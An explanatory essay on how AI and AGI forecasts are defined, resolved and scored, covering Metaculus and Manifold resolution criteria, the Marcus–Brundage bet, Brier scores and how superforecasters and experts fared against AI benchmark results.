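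*2025 in AI predictions*, a collection on LessWrong, shows how much forecasts differ in how easily they can be checked. One forecaster thought it very likely that fully operational data centres of at least one gigawatt would exist before mid-2026, which people can check. Another wrote that AGI was coming in 2026, "more likely than not", which gives a rough probability but doesn't define AGI. Sceptics are no more careful. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, Marcus forecast that AI would become an election issue in the American midterms, which is fairly easy to judge. He also expected the 2025 craze for the software company Oracle to look in hindsight like "the beginning of the end", which is vague enough that he could defend it for years.

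### A sceptic on the Effective Altruism Forum

In the spring of 2025, a sceptic predicted on the Effective Altruism Forum that AGI would neither exist nor be imminent on 1 January 2030. The sceptic gave more than a dozen reasons, among them AI's failures at simple puzzles, its small effect on productivity and stock market investors' apparent lack of interest. The sceptic also called the people most focused on short timelines insular and intolerant of disagreement. Many of those people read the forum, and several replied at length.

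The replies improved the argument. The sceptic had written that AI progress did not look like exponential growth faster than Moore's law. A reader answered with a trend that doubled about four times as often as Moore's law. The sceptic kept the underlying point but eventually conceded that the comparison was a mistake, because almost anything can grow quickly for a short time. Going from one sandwich on Monday to two on Tuesday, for example, is a much faster doubling than Moore's law. Another reader objected to a list of 0.0% scores on ARC-AGI-2, the second version of Chollet's test, because later figures put one model at 1.5%. The sceptic replied that the list had been accurate when the test's makers published it that March.

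Someone on the sceptic's side of the thread also offered to bet one of the critics up to $10,000 against short timelines, or against what they supposedly imply for things like unemployment and economic growth. Such an offer makes people say which outcome they expect and how sure they are, and refusing one is at least a little embarrassing.

The sceptic explained in advance how to read future results on ARC-AGI-2. A high score would show some progress towards AGI, several years without one would show that progress was slow, and even 100% would not show that a system was AGI. Latent Space reports that Astra scored 95.0%, about 17 months after the post. This was quick, given that the sceptic had hoped someone would solve the test within a few years. The result counts against the post's picture of slow, modest improvement but does not settle its forecast about 2030.

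Even so, the forecast gave no probability and defined neither "AGI" nor "imminent". If AI in 2029 does most office work but can't run a household, both sides will be able to claim they were right. The blog post *Primitives for Sane Conversation About AI* (Colin, 2026) suggests that much of the arguing on Reddit and Hacker News is about words, and that people should first settle whether they take AGI to include consciousness, unlimited power or unlimited scale.

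A LessWrong post argued that the dispute over whether AGI has arrived suggests that it is close. It compared the dispute to friends planning a trip to New York, who agree on the destination and only start arguing about which theatre they meant once they are nearly there. Objections in the comments weakened the argument. One commenter replied that people also disagree about what the Second Coming will look like. Others said everyone already knew that machines had passed some of the old tests, so the quarrel about what those tests meant added no evidence.

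Even a forecast with a number and a date can be hard to judge. One user of the Effective Altruism Forum predicted that the leading AI companies' combined annualised revenue would reach about $17 billion by the end of 2025, and the organisers of the forecasting exercise put the result at about $30.5 billion. The user admitted having done badly but suspected that the organisers' 2024 baseline was too low, which would have made the growth look faster than it was.

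*Hurtling through 2026* (2026) revisits ten forecasts five months before they were due. One, written in January, was that AI would not be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. Because AI was proving dozens of obscure theorems, the author had decided that this forecast was plainly wrong, but found the case more ambiguous on a closer look. The forecast was hard to judge even though nobody was trying to dodge a bet or win an argument.

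## How prediction platforms and public bets decide what counts

Prediction platforms try to settle what a prediction means before its date passes, whereas people on forums usually start arguing about it afterwards. Somebody turns the claim into a question with *resolution criteria*, the written rules for settling it. People then forecast the answer or bet on it, and eventually an authorized person rules on what happened.

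In October 2026, the investor Nathan Benaich ended the nine predictions in his annual *State of AI Report* with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that the report doesn't define AGI, so it is unclear how anyone could mark the prediction a year later. Benaich is more careful than most forecasters. He grades himself every year, and he counted two of his previous ten predictions as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. When a prediction has several conditions, he marks it on all of them rather than just the easiest. But before anyone could mark "AGI 2027", he would have to say which abilities count, who tests them, whether an unreleased model qualifies, and whether the date is when a company builds the system or when it tells the public.

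### Who rules

On Metaculus, people submit probabilities or ranges of dates and earn points for accuracy, without betting anything. The site combines their answers into a community forecast, giving recent answers more weight. Its staff normally decide how a question resolves, although some questions have their own procedure.

Manifold uses play money, called mana. Anyone can open a market on almost anything, and whoever opens it normally decides how it resolves. This produces many more questions about AI than a careful staff could write, but traders have to guess how the creator will rule as well as what will happen.

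On Polymarket, people bet real money by buying shares that pay one dollar if they are right. In the market *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?*, which concerns the company's value when it sells shares to the public, a bet that the figure would fall between $1.5 trillion and $1.75 trillion cost 68.3 cents, and a bet that it would not cost 37.3 cents. The first bet is worth making only for someone who thinks the chance is above 68.3%, and the second only for someone who thinks it is below 62.7%. Neither is worthwhile for someone whose estimate falls in between. The site displayed 66%, a reasonable summary of what traders believed.

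Polymarket has generally let anyone propose an outcome by putting down a deposit. If others keep disputing it, holders of a cryptocurrency token vote, and they may have bet on the result themselves. Kalshi, an American competitor, decides outcomes itself from sources it names in advance. Either method can be used without much trouble to settle bets on a company's valuation, which people can work out from the share price. Someone who lost money on whether a machine is generally intelligent would find the ruling much harder to accept.

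### Metaculus' "weakly general AI"

The most quoted question about AGI is *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), which Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of Metaculus, opened on 18 January 2020. Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) reproduces the rules. A single system has to do four things, all of which Aguirre thought a typical college-educated person could easily do:

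- **Conversation.** It must reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a contest for chatbots.
- **Common sense.** It must score at least 90% on a robust set of *Winograd schemas*, or on a similar test where people also score at least 90%. An example is "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", where the system has to say what "it" refers to. If "big" becomes "small", the answer changes from the trophy to the suitcase.
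- **School mathematics.** It must match the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, from images of the pages. In 2016 that took a score of 600 out of 800. Its training data must include fewer than ten SAT exams.
- **A video game.** It must learn *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms within the equivalent of 100 hours of play.

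Researchers had good reason to choose the last task, a 1984 game in which an explorer searches an underground maze for keys and treasure. Most mistakes are fatal, so a program that learns by trial and error gets almost no points to learn from. DeepMind's 2015 Atari program, which played many other games better than people, scored zero.

The system also has to be "unified", because Aguirre wanted to rule out four specialised programs packaged as one. For example, it should be able to explain how it solved an SAT problem, or name the objects on the screen while it plays a game.

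The question can resolve either by a demonstration or by a confident and credible statement from a system's developers that it meets the criteria. If people disagree, Aguirre and two AI experts he chooses vote. The official date is then the day somebody first described the system and its abilities in public, even if the ruling comes much later.

### Why the question stayed open

Many people think AI has nearly met these criteria, or met them long ago. The software researcher Matuschak wrote that GPT-4 was almost there, and was fairly confident that a specially trained version could manage everything except the Atari game. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), in February 2026 the business professor Ethan Mollick counted three of the four tasks as done, all but the Atari game. He credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with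 the SAT.

Those are three different models, though a newer one can presumably do what the older ones did. The claim about GPT-3 is also generous, since OpenAI's own paper reported just under 90% on the original Winograd schemas and about 78% on Winogrande, the harder set Aguirre had given as an example. Later models have done better, but Mollick's list illustrates how people come to feel that a test has been passed without checking the pass mark.

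The Turing test, one of the four tasks, depends on the Loebner Silver Prize, a contest last held in 2019. *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?* explains that to win the silver medal, a program has to convince judges that the *human* is the machine. No program ever did, so Metaculus' staff had to work out what kind of test a winner would have had to pass. Since past judges had asked the chatbots Winograd schemas, the staff concluded that judges must be reasonably well informed and must actively try to expose the machine. This is why *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) called this test the hardest of the four tasks. GPT-4.5 convinced most of its judges in Jones and Bergen's experiment, but those judges were not experts and had only five minutes.

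The SAT task has the opposite problem, because the mathematics is now trivial but the limit on how many SAT papers a system may have trained on is almost impossible to meet. Companies train models on internet text that contains many old exams, and no company is likely to remove them to satisfy a Metaculus question. Read strictly, the rules could exclude a system that had proved the Riemann hypothesis because its training data included eleven SAT papers. Aguirre presumably wanted to stop a system from passing by memory. AI's recent proofs show that it can do mathematics it has not seen before, so a sensible panel might waive the limit, but the rules don't explicitly allow this.

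The *Montezuma's Revenge* requirement remains because hardly anyone has a reason to have an AI play the game. Matuschak thought GPT-4 was too slow to play in real time, although the rule allows the "equivalent" of 100 hours, which might permit pausing the game while the model thinks. OODA Loop's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* reports that an enthusiast had Astra finish *Portal*, a three-dimensional puzzle game, for what would have cost $571 at OpenAI's list prices. A hobbyist could probably afford a similar run at *Montezuma's Revenge*, but somebody would also have to organise the Turing test, preferably with the same system.

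OpenAI could declare that a model meets the criteria, but its president's talk of an "AGI era" doesn't count as such a declaration. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes a report of the Astra briefing at which Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, he replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, and described it as a "mission concept or spiritual concept". These descriptions are too vague to resolve a forecasting question with specific criteria, such as performance on an Atari game.

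Even after a successful demonstration, the panel would have to decide what belongs to the "single unified software system". Modern models usually write programs, call other software and keep notes between steps. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard set-up, in which Astra scored 62.7%, already lets a model carry forward notes it chose to keep. If Astra wrote a small program to steer Montezuma's explorer, some judges would consider it one system using a tool, while others would consider it the kind of cobbled-together machine that Aguirre meant to exclude.

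### What the median date measures

In July 2023, Lifeboat's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* put the community forecast for human-like AI at January 2026, about 25 years earlier than the forecast from early 2020. The forecast has since moved both earlier and later.

| Date of the forecast | Median date for weakly general AI | Time left until then |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July 2025 | 2 May 2027 | 21½ months |
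| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | 23½ months |
| 20 June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | 24 months |
| 26 October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 10 months |

Metaculus's median date moved from May 2027 in the July 2025 forecast to the middle of 2028 in June 2026, but forecasters need not have become more sceptical about AI. The July 2025 forecast gave a 25% chance that the question would resolve before 28 December 2025, 50% before 2 May 2027 and 75% before 9 May 2030. When 2025 ended with the question still open, that ruled out the first 25%. The new median splits the remaining 75% in half, so it is the date by which the old forecast gave a 25% + 37.5% = 62.5% chance, which falls somewhere in 2028. Someone who had learned only that the question hadn't resolved yet should therefore have moved their median later by roughly a year or more, which is about how far the Metaculus date moved.

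The passage of time alone can't explain the return to 2027, because it can only push a median later. Forecasters must have changed their minds about AI, or about how soon somebody would run the tests. Astra and the mathematical results both arrived in those four months, but we can't tell from the numbers alone which of them mattered.

In October Metaculus still listed the question as open, with a quarter of the probability before 23 September 2026, a date that had already passed. That could still be reasonable, because the official date is when somebody first described the system, so a later ruling could choose Astra or an even older model. But some of those forecasts may be out of date, since people don't always return to a question they answered months ago.

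### The stricter question

A second Metaculus question, about the first "general AI system" without the word "weakly", has much harder criteria. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a play-money copy, repeats them in full. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test that includes images and audio, in which judges have to ask questions designed to expose the machine. It must average 90% on a large set of exam questions from many fields, with at least 75% in every field, and solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt. It must also be able to control a robot well enough to assemble a detailed 1:8 scale model of a 1979 Ferrari racing car, or something equivalent, from instructions written for people.

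These are tasks that "at least some humans" can do, whereas almost any graduate should manage the weaker set. The rules for settling the question are also better, because a committee of the question's author and two experts can resolve it by majority vote without waiting for a demonstration or a company's statement. The question therefore can't stay open merely because nobody has tried to build the car.

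The median for this question was June 2033 in October 2025 and February 2033 in June 2026. By October 2026 it was 8 November 2030, three years after the date for weakly general AI. Neither date is a forecast of when machines will take over office work, because a company could automate every desk job without a robot that can build a model car.

The site's other questions can give odd results when combined. Forecasters expect the first superintelligent AI about 28 months after weak AGI, which would be January 2030 if weak AGI arrived on its median date. That is ten months before the median date for general AI. Part of the explanation is that medians can't be added in this way, and that only 357 people answered the superintelligence question, compared with about 1,900 for general AI. But someone could also consistently expect superintelligence first, because the general AI question requires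 a robot to assemble a model Ferrari.

### The letter of a rule and its purpose

A precise rule may miss what people wanted to know, but a rule that refers to it directly leaves more to somebody's judgement. In Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, traders bet on whether a system that meets even the stricter criteria will fall short of AGI. The market resolves when the Metaculus question does, and the answer is yes if the market's creator then feels it would be absurd to call the winning system AGI. As a rough guide, the creator suggests asking whether anything fundamental would prevent the system from running a company, developing medicines or fighting a war, given enough computing power and other resources.

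The market stood at 76%, but this is weak evidence against Metaculus because only a handful of people had traded, for tiny amounts of play money, and they were partly forecasting one person's feelings. If the creator is unsure, the market may resolve to the average opinion of a few AI safety researchers whom the creator likes.

Leaving the decision to experts causes other disputes. Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* refers to the Metaculus question but resolves yes only if "industry experts" agree that weak AGI has arrived. One user refused to bet on those terms, writing that industry experts sell the product, so asking them is like asking a car salesman how good the car is. Others asked what would happen if nobody ran the Turing test, or if experts called a system weak AGI although it couldn't finish *Montezuma's Revenge*. The creator, Victor Li, answered that he would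 resolve the question yes if he and most industry experts thought a system qualified, and that he would use common sense to decide whether the experts agreed.

Li also mentioned that he had bet on no, because he expected AI to deserve the name but doubted that the experts would admit it. His bet shows that a ruling can differ from the event it is supposed to judge. Nobody accused him of cheating, and he had disclosed the bet, but a court wouldn't let a judge bet on the verdict.

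A better-known market was about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for the world's best school students. In early 2022 the AI researcher Paul Christiano gave less than an 8% chance that an AI would win a gold medal by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave more than 16%. Yudkowsky had noticed that an existing challenge required the AI to be open source before the contest began. He called this the kind of "foolish little real-world obstacle" that can make a prediction officially false even when the machine can do the task, and he forecast only whether the ability would exist.

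Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* was to resolve yes if either man acknowledged that an AI had succeeded, but traders argued at length about what the two men had meant. In the winter before the 2025 contest, one trader proposed giving OpenAI's newest models the 2024 problems and resolving the market immediately if they scored high enough for gold. Another, Eric Neyman, objected that the forecasts were about an AI built before the contest it took. A later model might have read the solutions. The first trader thought the model's date shouldn't matter if OpenAI could confirm that it had never seen the problems, since the ability would then exist.

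The condition about dates was meant to prevent memorisation, so it served no purpose if the model had not memorised anything. But outsiders can check when a company built a model much more easily than what data it was trained on. Christiano sided with Neyman, saying that he would judge only by the 2025 contest. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) records that a Google DeepMind system then scored 35 out of 42 points in that contest, enough for gold. If it had won silver, the traders' dispute over the 2024 problems might have remained unresolved.

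Manifold users know about these difficulties but still run into them. *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?* includes a question on whether mainstream commentators will have stopped expecting the hype to pass and come to accept AI as "the next big thing", although the market's creator promised to avoid questions that nobody could resolve accurately.

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write "AI 2027", complains in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that prediction markets and Metaculus cover few questions and "are constantly trying to screw you over by gaming resolution criteria". He hopes that AI forecasters will do better, since they now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions and will answer whatever anyone asks. They should help with the shortage of questions, but someone who asks an AI forecaster when AGI will arrive still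 has to define AGI, and checking the answer later requires the same kind of rules and rulings.

Alexander has also been on the other side of such a dispute. In 2022 he bet a reader that within three years an AI image generator would get at least three of five complicated scenes right in every detail. One was a stained-glass window of a woman in a library, with a raven on her shoulder and a key in its mouth. Three months later he announced that he had won, using a Google model that would not draw people and drew robots instead. Readers objected to the robots and to several of the details, and he withdrew the claim. In July 2025 he announced again that he had won, after an OpenAI model drew all the scenes correctly.

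### The bet between Marcus and Brundage

A bet between two people can have more complicated terms than a public question, because only two people have to accept them. On 30 December 2024, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Marcus and Miles Brundage bet on the ten tasks that Marcus later cited against Jensen Huang. If AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice.

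The bet leaves out robots so that its outcome won't depend on advances in hardware. The work can't be split among ten separate systems, but people may adapt a system to each task to some degree, within a budget of roughly $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort per task. A panel that both bettors accept will judge the result, with broad discretion and months to deliberate if needed.

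The judges are to decide whether a task is technically *feasible* for AI, so it can count as a success even if nobody has tried it. The judges may then have to guess, but if Aguirre had included such a clause in 2020, forecasters wouldn't have to wait for somebody to test AI on an Atari game.

The odds reveal less about the two men than they seem to. Let *p* be the chance that AI can do eight tasks in time. Brundage gains $2,000 for his charity with probability *p* and loses $20,000 with probability 1 − *p*, so he breaks even when

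2,000 × *p* = 20,000 × (1 − *p*), or *p* = 20,000 ÷ 22,000 ≈ 91%.

Brundage should want this bet only if he puts his chance of winning above 91%, which fits his forecast, recorded in *2025 in AI predictions*, of something "pretty clearly superhuman in most respects by end of 2027". Marcus should accept if he puts Brundage's chance below 91%. If he puts it at 5%, his charity's expected net gain is $18,900, and at 50% it is still $9,000. His acceptance therefore doesn't show whether he is a convinced sceptic or thinks Brundage will probably win but is less than 91% sure. They added a note warning readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds.

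Marcus has been more direct elsewhere. In December 2026, he told a conference in Dubai that AGI would not be reached in 2027, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *NYU profesöründen "2027'de yapay genel zekaya ulaşılamayacak" öngörüsü*. He attached no probability to this prediction.

Marcus and Brundage also promised to donate their stakes whoever wins. Brundage will give $20,000 and Marcus $2,000, and the winner will choose where all $22,000 goes. Losing costs neither of them extra money, so they are mainly risking their reputations. Both are well known for their views on AI, so this may matter more to them than money.

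In Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, 54 forecasters gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning soon after the two men announced the bet. If the forecasters were right, Brundage had accepted an expected loss of about $16,300.

### Where the ten tasks stand

The judges have not ruled on anything yet. The latest published assessment of the whole list, in *2025 in AI predictions*, is from the end of 2025 and doesn't go through the tasks one by one. It found that AI could perhaps pass the reading task but could do fewer than four of the ten, as Marcus had predicted a year earlier. The table adds what evidence from 2026 suggests.

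| Task | Compared with | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film, including its jokes and plot twists | Ordinary adults | Open; the film must be one the system has not read about |
| Answer questions about a new novel | Ordinary adults | Perhaps done by the end of 2025 |
| Write short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts | Ordinary adults | Open; *New York Times* obituaries set the standard |
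| Learn almost any new video game within hours | Ordinary adults | Mixed evidence |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Experts | Open |
| Reliably write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code | Experts | Open; joining up existing libraries does not count |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre books, fiction and non-fiction | The very best people | Open; no written test |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | The very best people | Open; no written test |
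| Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre discoveries | The very best people | Disputed; the mathematics of 2026 comes closest |
| Turn proofs from the literature into computer-checkable form | The very best people | Strong evidence, but no result on the agreed test |

The verdict on the video-game task depends heavily on which evidence is used. Astra finished *Portal* in a day, but the game came out in 2007 and instructions for it are all over the internet. In *Minecraft*, the model got further than any other AI in a 141-hour test, but after an exploding monster killed it, it spent several hours farming potatoes, according to Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes*. Epoch AI tested three slightly older models on a complicated board game, *Earthborne Rangers*. Even with a strategy guide, they finished far behind an expert human, who completed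 20 of the 21 objectives. ARC-AGI-3, on which Astra's best score was close to perfect, is probably the fairest evidence, because its games are unfamiliar. But those games are small, and Marcus and Brundage wrote "almost any new video game", which includes larger ones.

Before 2026, the proof-checking task looked like one of the hardest. Marcus and Brundage softened it after mathematicians discussed the wording. The AI must now succeed on all 20 papers in a set drawn from different areas of mathematics, each relying on results that were already in formal libraries or a short step away. The formal version of the Riemann proof and Astra's work on the Navier–Stokes proof suggest that AI is close to doing this, if it can't already. A judge could still object that both proofs came from AI systems, whereas the task is about papers that people wrote for each other, leaving out steps they thought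 too obvious to include.

The same proofs are the best candidates for a Nobel-calibre discovery. There is no Nobel Prize in mathematics, so the panel would first have to decide whether a theorem is a scientific discovery, and then whether it shifted a paradigm. The task also allows only "little or no human involvement". Marcus says that an exceptional mathematician guided the Riemann proof for months, which would disqualify it.

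Even if AI does all six tasks that call for ordinary adults or experts, Brundage needs two of the last four to win. One can be the proof-checking task, but the other must be a Pulitzer-calibre book, an Oscar-calibre screenplay or a Nobel-calibre discovery. When the bet was announced, a reader pointed out that very few people could do any of these three, so success would indicate something closer to superintelligence than AGI. The bet is stricter than most definitions of AGI, and its result may depend on whether a few judges like a novel, so a one-task win for Marcus would be poor evidence that AI is weak.

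### An earlier bet, and a single judge

In 2022 Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, who then expected AI to advance fairly slowly, offered an even bet to anyone with short timelines. They bet that no more than one of a list of milestones would occur before 1 January 2026. The list included a score above 80% on every subject in a large collection of exam questions and a training run on hardware that would cost $1 billion to buy. Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* repeats the terms.

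An even-odds bet breaks even at 50%, so Barnett and Besiroglu's offer showed that they thought they would probably win. That is far more informative than Marcus's "below 91%". Both conceded before the deadline, Barnett in March 2023, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4, and Besiroglu that December. No panel had to rule, because the milestones were mostly measurable and both men were willing to admit they had lost.

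Besiroglu has since changed sides. In 2025 he bet the mathematician Daniel Litt, at three to one in his favour, that within five years AI would be able to write number theory papers good enough for the *Annals of Mathematics*, for at most $100,000 each. If he wins three dollars for every dollar he risks, he needs only a 25% chance of winning to break even, so this bet too is weaker evidence of what he believes than an even one would be.

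Michael Druggan and an opponent who posts as ludwigABAP have a $1,000 bet on whether AI will have produced any interesting mathematical research by the end of 2030. They didn't define "interesting" and agreed to ask Litt instead.

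## Whose forecasts came true

The big questions about AGI are still open, but the target dates of many narrower AI forecasts have passed since 2022. These forecasts can be used to compare how accurate different groups were, if they are scored fairly.

### Scoring a probability

Forecasters usually measure accuracy with the *Brier score*, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. It is the square of the difference between the probability the forecaster gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

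In 2022 a group of superforecasters (people with a proven record of accuracy in past forecasting tournaments) gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI did so in July 2025, which gave the superforecasters a score of

(0.023 − 1)<sup>2</sup> ≈ 0.95

A group of AI experts gave the gold medal an 8.6% chance and scored 0.84. If Yudkowsky's "more than 16%" meant exactly 16%, he scored 0.71, which is still much worse than a forecast of 50% would have scored. AI Forecast Ledger nevertheless lists the gold medal as a hit for him, meaning only that he gave it a higher chance than Christiano did.

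Under the Brier score, where lower is better, someone who believes the chance is *p* but announces *q* expects a score of *p*(1 − *q*)<sup>2</sup> + (1 − *p*)*q*<sup>2</sup>. This is lowest when *q* equals *p*, so exaggerating in either direction makes the expected score worse.

*Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) describes a contest run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, with questions about events such as changes of leadership in Russia and Zimbabwe. To win, a team had to move its forecasts quickly towards 0 for things that didn't happen and towards 1 for things that did, while avoiding the steep penalties for confident mistakes. The Good Judgment Project won, and its best method was on the right side of 50% in 86.2% of its daily forecasts. The project called its best participants superforecasters. Their record is impressive, but it mostly concerns politics and economics over a year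 or two.

One terrible score is weak evidence that a forecaster has poor judgment. Someone who correctly gives a 2.3% chance to each of 43 unrelated events should expect about one of them to happen. If one does, the forecaster will score 0.95 on that question and almost zero on the other 42, for an excellent average of about 0.02. We need the superforecasters' other forecasts to tell whether they were unlucky or wrong about AI.

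### The tournament of 2022

The Olympiad forecast came from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, just before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The institute wanted to know whether people with opposing views could persuade each other, and whether accurate short-range forecasters hold distinctive views about the long run. It recruited 169 people, of whom 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and related dangers. (Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, has these two numbers the other way round, but 88 superforecasters answered one of the questions about AI.)

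The tournament had four stages. Participants first forecast alone. They then discussed their forecasts in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, and after that in mixed teams. In the last stage, they read another team's summary of the arguments before giving their final forecasts.

The institute offered money for accurate forecasts and for arguments that helped other people forecast better. Participants couldn't wait until 2100 to be paid, so for questions beyond 2030 it used *reciprocal scoring*, which rewards people for predicting what other participants will say. Those who scored best gave lower estimates of risk. But Hadshar points out that superforecasters outscored experts only because they were better at predicting each other, and they are a small group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together.

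The final median answers about AI were far apart:

| Question | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| The philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists by 2030 | 1% | 9% |
| Date of "advanced AI" | 2060 | 2046 |

"Advanced AI" meant a system that could pass four tests, including a two-hour Turing test and the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. Only nine experts gave a date for advanced AI, and only five answered the question about Bostrom.

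*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion did not materially move either side towards the other. Superforecasters' dates for advanced AI did move closer together, with their standard deviation shrinking by 38%, while the standard deviation of the AI experts' dates grew by 35%.

Karger and colleagues suggest that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought, and did so more freely on long-range questions, where they could not soon be proved wrong. As evidence, they note that the people most worried about AI made particularly extreme forecasts for the long range but not for the short range. Those people also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

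Participants who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gave more mundane explanations. One recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single forecast about pandemics, waiting over a week for feedback, and working with about a dozen mostly anonymous users. Another doubted that written comment threads were suitable for discussing such complicated subjects. According to a reader, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. These explanations don't rule out confirmation bias, and a second tournament with small teams and live conversation could help distinguish between them.

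The forecasters most and least concerned about AI agreed surprisingly well on 45 shorter-run indicators, which makes their dispute hard to settle by waiting a few years. If two people expect the same things to happen by 2030, their forecasts will be about equally accurate in 2030, whichever of them is right about 2100.

By the middle of 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports how much probability each group had given to the AI results that occurred:

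| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI on all four questions, not just the Olympiad, and superforecasters did so by more each time. The experts had given the Olympiad result 3.7 times as much probability as the superforecasters had, so by Bayes' rule that result alone should multiply the odds that the experts understood AI better by 3.7. Doing the same for all four questions multiplies the odds by about 65, which is far too much because the results aren't independent.

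Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, partly because experts did worse on climate technology. Experts expected more from it than superforecasters did, as they had with AI, where higher expectations made them more accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Both groups predicted at least 30 times too much carbon capture from the air, and experts predicted about twice as much as superforecasters.

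Individual members of both groups did no better than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, so "no change" was usually a good answer. Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy a good deal, but still did not beat extending the trend. The institute also found no significant link between accuracy on the 38 questions and beliefs about long-term risk, so these results don't show whose fears about AI are best founded.

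### What enthusiasts expected of 2025

A group with much higher expectations did better on benchmarks. Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked its followers to forecast AI's progress over the year, and 421 did. Half of them expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
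|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Machine-learning research problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software faults | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

Forecasting FrontierMath was easier than it appears from the table, because OpenAI's o3 model had already raised the best score to 24% by the time some people answered. Even so, the forecasts for FrontierMath and RE-Bench were almost exact, and the group overestimated progress on only one benchmark.

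People who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected them later. Someone can predict benchmark scores well and still have a long timeline, if they think the benchmarks measure little of what human-level AI would need. Epoch AI gives the example of Ege Erdil, who co-founded the AI company Mechanize and has argued for timelines of several decades.

The group was worse at predicting effects outside the laboratory. Its median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given people an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion instead of about $6.4 billion. But even tripling the correct figure, at the high end of the growth rates people had in mind, would have given only $19.2 billion.

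They overestimated how much the public would worry, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did. But they gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological and nuclear risks from medium to high, which it did. In these cases, people ready to believe in rapid progress underestimated how much customers would pay for AI and how useful it would be to an attacker.

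### Eighteen months of forecasts

By October 2026 the results looked even worse for cautious forecasters. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI the most. Experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were the main exception, and were slightly too optimistic. Anyone who expected their six-month promises to take six to 18 months would have done well.

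Todd argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, and readers accused him of falling for hype. He joined the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel that August and forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, higher than most people's forecasts. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Several months before Todd made his forecast, AI Digest's followers had predicted 40% for the end of 2025.

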